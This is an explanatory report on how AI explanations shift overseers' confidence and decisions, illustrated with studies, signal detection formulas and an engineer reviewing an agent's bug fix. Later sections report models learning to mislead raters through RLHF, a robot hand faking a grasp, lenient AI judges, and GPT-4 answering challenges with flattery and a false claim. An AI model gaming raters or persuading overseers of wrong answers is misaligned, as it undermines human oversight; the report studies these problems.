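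The customer's complaint and the colleague's discovery both come from outside the agent's explanation, and neither person was trying to fit it. If the engineer dismisses them because they don't fit, the engineer is filtering evidence by coherence, with the explanation as the starting belief. The simulations suggest that this works when the starting belief is nearly right and the contrary evidence is mostly random error. The engineer can't assume the explanation is nearly right, because that is what the review is meant to determine. It is also doubtful that the contrary evidence is random error, because two independent reports of signs of another fault are less likely to be random error than one.

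Contradictions in an explanation are useful evidence whoever wrote it. If it states in one place that the program sends each request once and in another that it repeats them, the engineer can tell without checking another source that at least one statement is false. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence, because a capable model can write a consistent account of a wrong diagnosis. To test the diagnosis further, the engineer needs a source that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. The payment company's log is a good candidate because, if repeated requests caused the double charges, it should show two matching requests from the checkout program for each affected order. The log would also show a charge from the second code path.

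## How a coherent account raises confidence

Students split 26 to 22 on Holyoak and Simon's libel case, so it was presumably a hard one. Yet when asked how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had reached the best possible verdict, three-quarters chose 4 or 5 and only 5% chose 1 or 2. If the case had a single best verdict, at most 26 students reached it, so at least 10 of the 36 who chose 4 or 5 did not.

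Confidence also seemed to grow without new evidence. Among students who stated a leaning before their verdict, average confidence rose from 3.36 at the leaning to 3.91 at the verdict. This rise is weaker evidence than the even split. The students' ratings of the arguments did not reliably change over the same period, so further re-rating cannot easily explain it. They may simply have been cautious when they gave their leaning, because they still expected to hear another judge's ruling on a related case. Students who never gave a leaning finished with almost the same confidence, 3.86.

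### From re-rated facts to a one-sided case

Holyoak and Simon attribute the high confidence to constraint satisfaction, a process through which the case no longer looks close by the time people reach a verdict.

Small changes in the ratings are enough to raise confidence. In the earlier calculation for the payments bug, each fact doubled or halved the odds that the fix works, which left the engineer at 50%. Suppose the engineer now believes that each favorable fact multiplies the odds by 2.5 and each contrary fact divides them by only 1.5. The odds become (2.5 × 2.5) / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.8 to 1, and confidence rises to 74%. The engineer still counts the customer's complaint as evidence against the fix, and no single rating has changed dramatically.

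This kind of confidence is hard to question for the person who has it. An engineer asked to justify the 74% can point to four facts and describe how they weighed each one, without mentioning the AI explanation that changed those weights.

The libel experiment fits this account but does not establish it. Having to choose a side could raise confidence by itself, and a student who chose 4 may have meant only that the verdict was the best anyone could reach in a difficult case.

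### Calibration, with an example

A rise in confidence is a problem only if accuracy does not rise with it. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) illustrates it with a perfectly calibrated person, who is right on about 70% of the judgments they report making with 70% confidence. Calibration can get much worse while discriminability, which is how well a person tells correct answers from incorrect ones, stays the same.

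Suppose an overseer judges 100 AI answers, of which 60 are right. The overseer finds half of them more convincing than the other half. In one version of the task the answers come with short explanations, and in the other with long ones that add 20 percentage points to the overseer's confidence in every answer:

| | Answers | Right | Confidence, short explanations | Confidence, long explanations |
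|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More convincing** | 50 | 35 (70%) | 70% | 90% |
| **Less convincing** | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50% | 70% |

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping judgments by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The average gap here is zero with short explanations and 20 points with long ones.

The overseer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both versions. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the overseer is more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

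The harm depends on how the overseer uses their confidence. An overseer who investigates every answer they are less than 80% confident in would check all 100 answers when the explanations are short, but only 50 when they are long, letting 15 wrong answers through.

### Longer explanations

Real explanations can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. These estimates measure confidence in the answer, not in the AI system as a whole or in the person's own understanding. Each participant judged 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had given to exam or trivia questions.

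In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored 59% to 60% on the measure from the example, where guessing scores 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so those probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The size of that error is less informative, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the exam questions correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Someone who had seen these models do better on ordinary questions would have overestimated them here even without reading an explanation.

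The second experiment, with 179 people, avoids this problem because the same questions appeared with different explanations. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure". People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favored no real difference.

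These participants knew little about the subjects. They also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging the model. The result may not fully apply to expert reviewers, because an engineer who knows the payment system well could check some of an explanation's claims from memory.

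The wording of the explanations also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it, which is reasonable if the wording is informative. Steyvers and colleagues therefore analyzed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Calibration and discriminability both improved, although people's own answers became no more accurate. Confident wording is thus useful when it tracks the model's chance of being right, but current practice gives an overseer little assurance that it does.

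### Confident wording and missed errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning itself. They recruited 800 people and showed each one a single everyday scenario with a picture, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some chains of reasoning were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The verdict could be right or wrong, judged by what most people think of the scenario. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error:

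| Error in the reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict was right | Reported an error when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4% | 27% |
| **Missing step** | 31% | 48% |
| **Contradiction** | 55% | 82% |
| **Invented detail** | 51% | 78% |

People were much less likely to find fault with reasoning that led to an acceptable verdict. This resembles a coherence shift, since the conclusion seems to affect how people judge the steps. But a wrong verdict is also fair evidence of an error in the reasoning, and nobody rated the steps before seeing the verdict.

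Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. They were also the most common fault in a separate check of proprietary models, where they affected 36% to 42% of the chains. Those models are now old, so the rate may have changed.

Park and colleagues also rewrote the chains in a confident, neutral or hedged tone without changing their content. Fewer people reported an error with the confident tone than with the neutral one, both when the verdict was right (31.2% versus 38.3%) and when it was wrong (52.0% versus 62.3%). The hedged tone produced almost the same results as the neutral one.

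These averages appear to include the sound chains, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But detection also fell for each type of planted error, and fell most for missing steps. If the three tones had equal numbers of people, each percentage comes from about 133 people, and either drop alone could be due to chance.

Park and colleagues did not find that a confident tone made people trust the system more. They measured trust in the AI by asking participants whether they would let it make similar judgments without human review. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust went from 3.58 to 3.54 when the verdict was right and from 1.78 to 1.76 when it was wrong. Agreement with the verdict also barely changed. These figures support the conclusion that people notice fewer errors when the tone is confident, which is narrower than the paper's claim that confident tones inflate reliance. An organization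 that monitored only its reviewers' trust would have missed this drop in noticed errors.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a study of 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese. Participants received difficult geography questions in that language and in English. They saw only the beginning of the AI's response, such as "It is most likely", so they had no answer or reasoning to inspect. They then chose whether to use the response or look the answer up later.

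Participants relied on strongly worded responses 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, and on weakly worded ones less often. Plain openings such as "The answer is" led to at least as much reliance as expressions of certainty, so leaving out expressions of doubt can be enough to make people rely on a model. The study measured whether participants chose to rely on a response, not how confident they felt in the AI, the answer or themselves.

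Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a person would accept a confident mistake by multiplying this reliance by the rate at which strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate is about 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

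None of these three studies measured how well people thought they understood the matter themselves. Koch suggests that fluent explanations also raise people's confidence in their own understanding, because it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from having read a clear one. This is plausible, but Koch supports it by citing Steyvers and colleagues, who asked people only about the model's answers.

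*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were right. Some participants also read the model's full written reasoning, and they accepted more answers but judged less accurately when they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of answers and 55.8% of their judgments were correct, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said it had not helped. This group had only 25 people, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. They may also have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

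People's confidence in their own judgments can also move toward the confidence an AI expresses. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found this effect in a randomized experiment, and it persisted after the AI was gone. It made most people's calibration worse. An engineer who has spent the morning with a very confident agent might therefore review a colleague's change too confidently in the afternoon.

Higher confidence is sometimes justified. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample is very small, but an explanation that contains correct and relevant information should raise both.

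In the largest test of people's confidence in their own choices, AI explanations did not change calibration, the relationship between confidence and accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. The explanations did not change accuracy either, though people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none.

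This is good evidence against a general rule that explanations damage calibration, but participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they could correct overconfidence. The engineer may wait weeks to learn whether the fix worked, or never find out. The researchers also defined calibration by how steeply accuracy rises with confidence. That slope might not change if confidence rose equally for every answer, as in the example above.

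### What higher confidence costs

An overseer who feels sure has less reason to open the payment log or ask a colleague. The evidence for this is suggestive and mostly correlational. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the browsing of 199 people who answered factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People who already trusted chatbots checked its answers less. But checking depended more on the person than on the answer, and some people always checked while others never did. An explanation that raises confidence in one answer may therefore have little effect on whether people in either group check it.

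Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 uses of AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. An engineer overseeing an agent may therefore be quicker to question it if they are sure of their own skill, and slower if they are confident in its answer.

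People can also check less even as their confidence falls. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with an AI system's help. Some saw an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning. They were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no scores, yet they searched the web and opened the linked sources less. The researchers think people relied on the scores in place of outside checks. If so, a display meant to make overseers careful could lead them to check less.

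Few people check much to begin with. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the sources, and were still highly satisfied. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that AI explanations helped people verify answers faster without lowering their accuracy, though the explanations also increased reliance on the AI. These studies looked at searches, clicks and speed, so it is a further inference that confident overseers also refer fewer cases to colleagues or specialists.

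### Length and wording without re-rating

All of the AI results so far have a simpler explanation than a coherence shift. People may treat length and confident wording as signs of quality and become more confident without changing their view of the evidence. Steyvers and colleagues favor this interpretation of their own results and say that people processed the explanations shallowly. It is close to the only possible interpretation of the study by Rathi and colleagues, because participants had no evidence to re-rate.

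However, length and wording do not explain everything. A long explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, and Steyvers and colleagues did not test the two separately, which they could have done by adding words that carried no argument. Marusich and colleagues kept their explanations similar in length and reading difficulty, and found that the extremely persuasive ones did not increase reliance more than the neutral ones did. Readers seem to discount rhetoric when it is obvious. Park and colleagues' result is hard to explain on either account. A confident tone should have raised trust if people took it as a sign of quality, and raised agreement if it shifted their view of the case, but it did neither. The most likely explanation is that people read the steps less critically.

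The tasks also contained little conflicting evidence for a coherence shift to act on. A trivia question comes with an answer and some reasons for it, but nothing like the customer's complaint or the second code path. The students in the libel case, by contrast, re-rated twelve conflicting arguments. The AI studies therefore neither directly support nor rule out a shift in overseers who face conflicting evidence.

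Both processes could also operate together. In the network model, a small early input in favor of approval was enough to decide the outcome. A long, confident explanation might supply that input before the overseer's assessment of any fact has changed.

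## What AI explanations do to overseers' decisions

Higher confidence does little harm if the overseer still makes the right decisions. Many experiments on AI explanations have measured decisions directly, usually by counting how often people follow the AI. People may follow it more often because explanations help them recognize right answers, or because they have started to approve more of its answers, whether right or wrong. Researchers can distinguish these causes with signal detection theory, which scientists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise.

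### Accepting more and judging better

Discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is written d'. The decision criterion, written c, measures how much support the judge requires before accepting an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Both come from two rates, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (W) and the share of right answers that the judge rejects (R):

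- d' = z(W) − z(R)
- c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d' means better judgment, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

Suppose that an overseer reviews 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Explanations could change the overseer's decisions in either of these ways:

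| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanations** | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Explanations make the overseer more lenient** | 50 | 16 | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| **Explanations make the overseer more discerning** | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of explanation raise the number of right answers accepted from 69 to 84, so a company that tracked only how often its reviewers accept right answers would see the same improvement with either kind. But the lenient overseer also accepts 50 wrong answers instead of 31. Overall accuracy falls by just two points, which is easy to overlook.

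Leniency is sometimes sensible. If 95% of the answers are right, the lenient overseer decides correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for the overseer without explanations. But companies usually employ overseers to catch the wrong answers, and the lenient overseer misses half of them.

### Reasons to reject a startup

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the AI was GPT-4, the proposals came from a competition on health equity, and 72 of the evaluators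 were experts.

People who saw a recommendation were 19% more likely to decide as the AI advised, especially when it advised rejection. Among those who also saw reasons, agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that people use an explanation's coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

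Of the research on AI explanations, this result comes closest to the subject of the juror experiments, but it is only a correlation, because the three conditions did not vary how coherent the reasons were. A proposal that is weak on every criterion will get a consistent explanation and also deserve rejection, so some of the agreement may have been correct.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, but that on subjective criteria people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts behaved alike. The difference between criteria fits a coherence shift, which should be largest where the evidence is open to interpretation. It also fits simple deference, because people have more reason to defer when they cannot settle a question themselves.

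Accounts of the study differ on whether people who saw the AI's reasons made better decisions than people with no AI. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 2026 version as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions while recommendations with reasons did not. In both versions, reasons made people more compliant but no more accurate than a bare recommendation did.

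The extra compliance does not appear in overall agreement. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the 2026 version, reports agreement of roughly 75% in both AI groups. In the group without AI, 54% of decisions matched what GPT-4 would have advised. The reasons mainly changed which advice people followed. People who saw them rejected more proposals, both those that a panel of four experts wanted to advance and those the panel would have rejected. In signal detection terms, this looks like a stricter criterion for advancing startups, and so a more lenient one for accepting the AI's rejections.

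Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave a more striking figure in a podcast, ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a proposal, evaluators overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw reasons. That is a very large drop in error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer correctly overrules. But the experiment used only 48 proposals, so GPT-4 can't have wrongly rejected many, and a few unusual ones could greatly affect both percentages. The rejections were also wrong only in the opinion of the four experts, and nobody yet knows which of these startups will succeed.

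Wright reports that the researchers blame persuasive text for replacing independent checking. If so, the evaluators stopped looking for the proposal's strengths, whereas a coherence shift would require them to see those strengths and discount them. But in the earlier version, mouse-tracking data showed that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective grounds for rejection overruled it more often, especially when it gave reasons. So reasons may have helped the people who examined them closely, at least when the reasons contained a claim that could be checked.

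### Following the wrong predictions

Marusich and colleagues had people predict students' grades and adults' incomes with help from an AI. Explanations made people follow the AI more but did not make them more accurate. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so following it more should have helped a little. The researchers ran an exploratory analysis to find out why it didn't.

Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only a prediction followed right ones clearly more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and the gap between them shrank. The analysis was unplanned, so it only suggests that people became less discerning as well as more lenient.

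Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. About 30% of people who saw a bare prediction and 31% who saw a neutral explanation beat the AI's accuracy, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide when they saw the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared, so they were evidently not just glancing at the text and clicking "agree".

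This task is more like the engineer's than a trivia question is, because each prediction came with a table of separate facts. For a student, these included weekly study time, absences and previously failed classes. The explanation drew on the same facts, and usually some of them supported each outcome. Someone persuaded that a student would pass might well have begun to see 10 absences as less serious. Marusich and colleagues recorded people's choices and confidence but not their views of the individual facts, so nobody knows whether this happened.

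### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Explanations can also greatly improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two very different tasks and got nearly opposite results.

The first task was a set of visual puzzles in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. In a small study, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. After the explanation, it was about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

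Students' early views also mattered. When a student's first answer conflicted with the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. This resembles the network model, in which an explanation had little effect once the network had settled on the opposite verdict. But the confident students may have switched less because they knew more, and switching less helps only when the AI is wrong.

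The researchers then compared different kinds of help, with 20 students in each group. Every student answered ten hard questions, and the AI was right on six. A separate study did the same with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues counted an AI error as corrected only if the student also found the right answer:

| | AI's right answers accepted | AI's errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
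|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles: AI explanation** | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| **Puzzles: probabilities** | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT: AI's answer alone** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **LSAT: AI explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **LSAT: expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **LSAT: probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The groups that saw probabilities were shown the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. On the puzzles, they corrected more than twice as many errors as the students who read explanations, but this comparison is weak. The differences in error correction across the puzzle groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and overall accuracy hardly differed. In addition, the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized puzzle-solving network, so the two groups faced different mistakes,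 some of which may have been easier to notice.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the researchers first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and concluded that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they replaced it with a more cautious version, which has a new title and finds no single kind of help best everywhere.

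The researchers also applied a deferral rule afterward to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second choice, and otherwise kept the student's own answer. It would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles, better than any group of students. But no students worked under this rule, and knowing that a system would settle the clear cases without them might lead them to put more or less effort into the others.

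The LSAT result is much firmer. Students who saw the AI's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only its answers, a highly statistically significant difference. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, like the discerning overseer in the earlier example. The gain in error correction alone is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

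A theory that fluent explanations always bias overseers would have to account for this result. One likely reason for it is that people can check an LSAT explanation directly against the question, since both are text, whereas to check a puzzle explanation they have to turn words back into shapes. The explanations may also have differed in quality. The LSAT ones came from a newer model, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell Claude how many shapes there were because it could not count them reliably. The studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

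The engineer with the payments bug faces both situations. The agent's claim that the change adds an identifier to repeated requests is easy to check against the code, much as a student checks an LSAT explanation. Checking the claim that repeated requests caused the double charges requires information from logs, customers and other parts of the program, not just a close reading of the explanation. Even on the LSAT, students with explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

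### Questioning the system

In all these experiments, people read a fixed explanation. At work they can ask questions, which seems a natural way to test the explanation. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 responded when the consultants tried to check its work.

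Challenging GPT-4 mostly produced more argument. After a consultant's first challenge, it gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it responded with apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort, but kept the conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one case, the response included an apology for "the confusion", followed by a claim that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

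The study documents what the model wrote, but Walsh does not report how often the consultants then accepted a wrong recommendation. The sample size is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) mentions 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who challenged the model. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily, which would cause a different problem if their first answer was right.

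The study still matters for overseers because each extra answer can add a new argument. If the engineer asks whether the second code path could be charging cards, an agent that behaves like GPT-4 will reply with reasons to think it isn't, which gives the engineer an argument against the one fact that the original explanation hadn't disputed. In the network model, this adds a direct negative link to the second code path, which previously lost value only through the verdict. The new argument might be correct, but a test of the second path would be better evidence.

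### When the overseer is another AI

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other models. Researchers can measure such a judge's criterion precisely, because a model can rate thousands of answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge proposed answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The same answers appeared with and without an explanation.

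On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one, a drop of 12.7 percentage points. When the explanation was a chain of thought, the drop was 13.8 points. But they also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Putting the averages for plain explanations into the formulas gives:

- **Without explanations:** d' = −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54, and c = ½ × (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46
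- **With explanations:** d' = −0.53 − (−1.15) = 0.62, and c = ½ × (−0.53 − 1.15) = −0.84

So the judges became much more lenient but no less discerning. Cai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from each judge's separate results, where the small rise in d' could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so looking at accuracy alone would have hidden the change.

The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. Generic text that resembled an explanation but gave no support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain explanations, as Marusich and colleagues also found in people. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so the effect is common among models but not universal.

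Explanations can also make AI judges stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a record of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. As these records became more detailed, the judges still caught nearly every error, but the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Discriminability stayed roughly flat, while the criterion rose from 0.94 to 1.58 on this report's scale, which reverses the sign used in the paper.

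This was partly because the judges often could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds, but more detailed records still led to more rejections in three of the five models. The other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, hardly changed.

The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues always showed the judge a review that exposed the error and told it to verify every claim, whereas the judges in the study by Cai and colleagues had to find the contrary evidence in a picture. A judge given the review has little chance of being fooled, and every extra claim gives it something else to doubt. Neither study gave its task to people, so neither shows that human overseers would respond the same way.

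### When a rater's approval becomes a reward

Raters' mistakes can carry over into a model, because training makes it more likely to produce whatever they approve. If explanations make raters lenient, the model gets more reward for explaining persuasively, even if its answers get worse.

The overseer from the first table shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose one model gives answers without explanations and is right 60% of the time. The overseer approves 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones, or 53.8% overall. A second model adds convincing explanations but is right only 40% of the time. If the explanations make the overseer more lenient, the overseer approves 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, or 63.6% overall. The worse model earns the higher reward, and would still do so if only 12% of its answers were right. If the explanations made the overseer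 more discerning instead, the second model would get only 43.2% of its answers approved and earn the lower reward.

In real training, raters often compare two answers to the same question, and both usually come with explanations. The answer with the more convincing explanation has an advantage, so training still rewards convincing explanations, but probably less strongly than in the example.

Developers have known for years that training an AI on human ratings can teach it to appear successful when it isn't. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. In some cases the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human-style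 feedback made a model's answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time, but no more correct, and the evaluators approved more of its wrong answers.

Researchers then tried to reward explanations that are easy to check. In 2024, a team at OpenAI trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a smaller model could verify, and also to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model. People also found the solutions written to be checkable easier to assess. Developers also came to rely more on rewards that don't need a rater, such as whether a program passes its tests or a computer accepts a proof. A model can't earn these rewards by persuading a rater, but they only work where a machine can check the answer, and a model may still find a way to pass a test without doing the task.

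AI judges now do some of the rating for much other work. Cai and colleagues note that these judges' ratings are used in both training and evaluation, so the leniency they measured could lead training to reward plausible explanations in the same way. An AI judge is cheaper than a human one and doesn't tire, but it can repeat the same error across millions of answers.

Rating each quality of an explanation separately may not solve the problem either. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, asked people to rate explanations of why a message might be a scam. Some explanations cited the real warning signs but played them down, for instance by calling a suspicious request "routine account verification". People rated these explanations 3.66 for seeming grounded in evidence, but only 3.00 for helpfulness. They noticed something was wrong, but a developer who rewarded high grounding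 ratings would still encourage explanations that cite a danger and dismiss it. The study covered only 18 messages and did not measure how serious each warning sign looked to people after they read the explanations.

### Deference, leniency or re-rated evidence

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people follow an AI system when it is wrong, and most of these reasons do not involve a change in how the evidence looks to the person.

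*To Trust or to Think* (2021) attributes overreliance to fast, intuitive thinking. People rarely examine each explanation closely and instead use rules of thumb, such as that a system able to explain itself is probably competent. Another account is that people choose how much effort to spend on checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task. People accepted the AI's answer, perhaps to save time. Passi and Singh's concern about reliable agents also fits this account. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who treat that concern as a problem of motivating the people who watch the system.

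People may also count the same information twice. An interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes people's tendency to ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, the engineer might treat the passing tests and the agent's recommendation as separate reasons to approve, although the agent based its recommendation on those tests. Like a coherence shift, this makes the engineer too confident, but it doesn't change how much weight the engineer gives the customer's complaint.

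The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about the facts that count against the AI's answer:

| Account | Why the overseer approves a wrong answer | How the contrary facts look afterward |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules of thumb** | A good explanation seems like a sign of a good answer | The same |
| **Cost of checking** | Checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth | The same, or never considered |
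| **Double counting** | The AI's advice seems independent of facts already known | The same |
| **Lower criterion** | The overseer requires less support than before | The same |
| **Coherence shift** | The evidence seems to favor approval | Weaker |

Several results look most like plain deference to the AI. People at MIT Solve moved much closer to the AI's view when they saw a recommendation without reasons, and nearly all the improvement on the visual puzzles came from the AI's answer alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts followed AI advice on skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. None of these results requires the AI to give reasons. They could still involve a coherence shift, because in the network model even a small input favoring one verdict could start one.

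A change of criterion describes other results well, including the leniency of most AI judges and the extra rejections at MIT Solve. An explanation can also shift the criterion against the AI. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which explanations emphasized either gender or task-relevant information. People overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation emphasized gender, because they suspected bias, but those decisions were no more accurate.

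The results fit a coherence shift best when reasons had an effect beyond that of the recommendation and the evidence left room for interpretation. At MIT Solve, reasons had an effect on subjective criteria, and agreement was higher when the reasons were consistent with one another. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed more wrong predictions while the facts against those predictions were still on the screen. The LSAT result fits none of the accounts of overreliance, because the explanations mostly helped.

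In signal detection analysis, c can't separate a coherence shift from a lower criterion. In the first table, the lenient overseer required less support to accept an answer, and the criterion fell by 0.50. If another overseer required as much support as ever, but the explanation made every answer, right or wrong, look half a standard deviation better supported, that overseer would also reject 50 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. The formulas would give the same d' and the same c for both overseers, and their decisions could be identical on every answer.

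A coherence shift could change sensitivity (d'). If people move toward whichever conclusion they already favor, an explanation could make the evidence seem stronger for some answers and weaker for others. Their judgment could then appear to improve, worsen or stay the same, depending on how often their early leanings are right.

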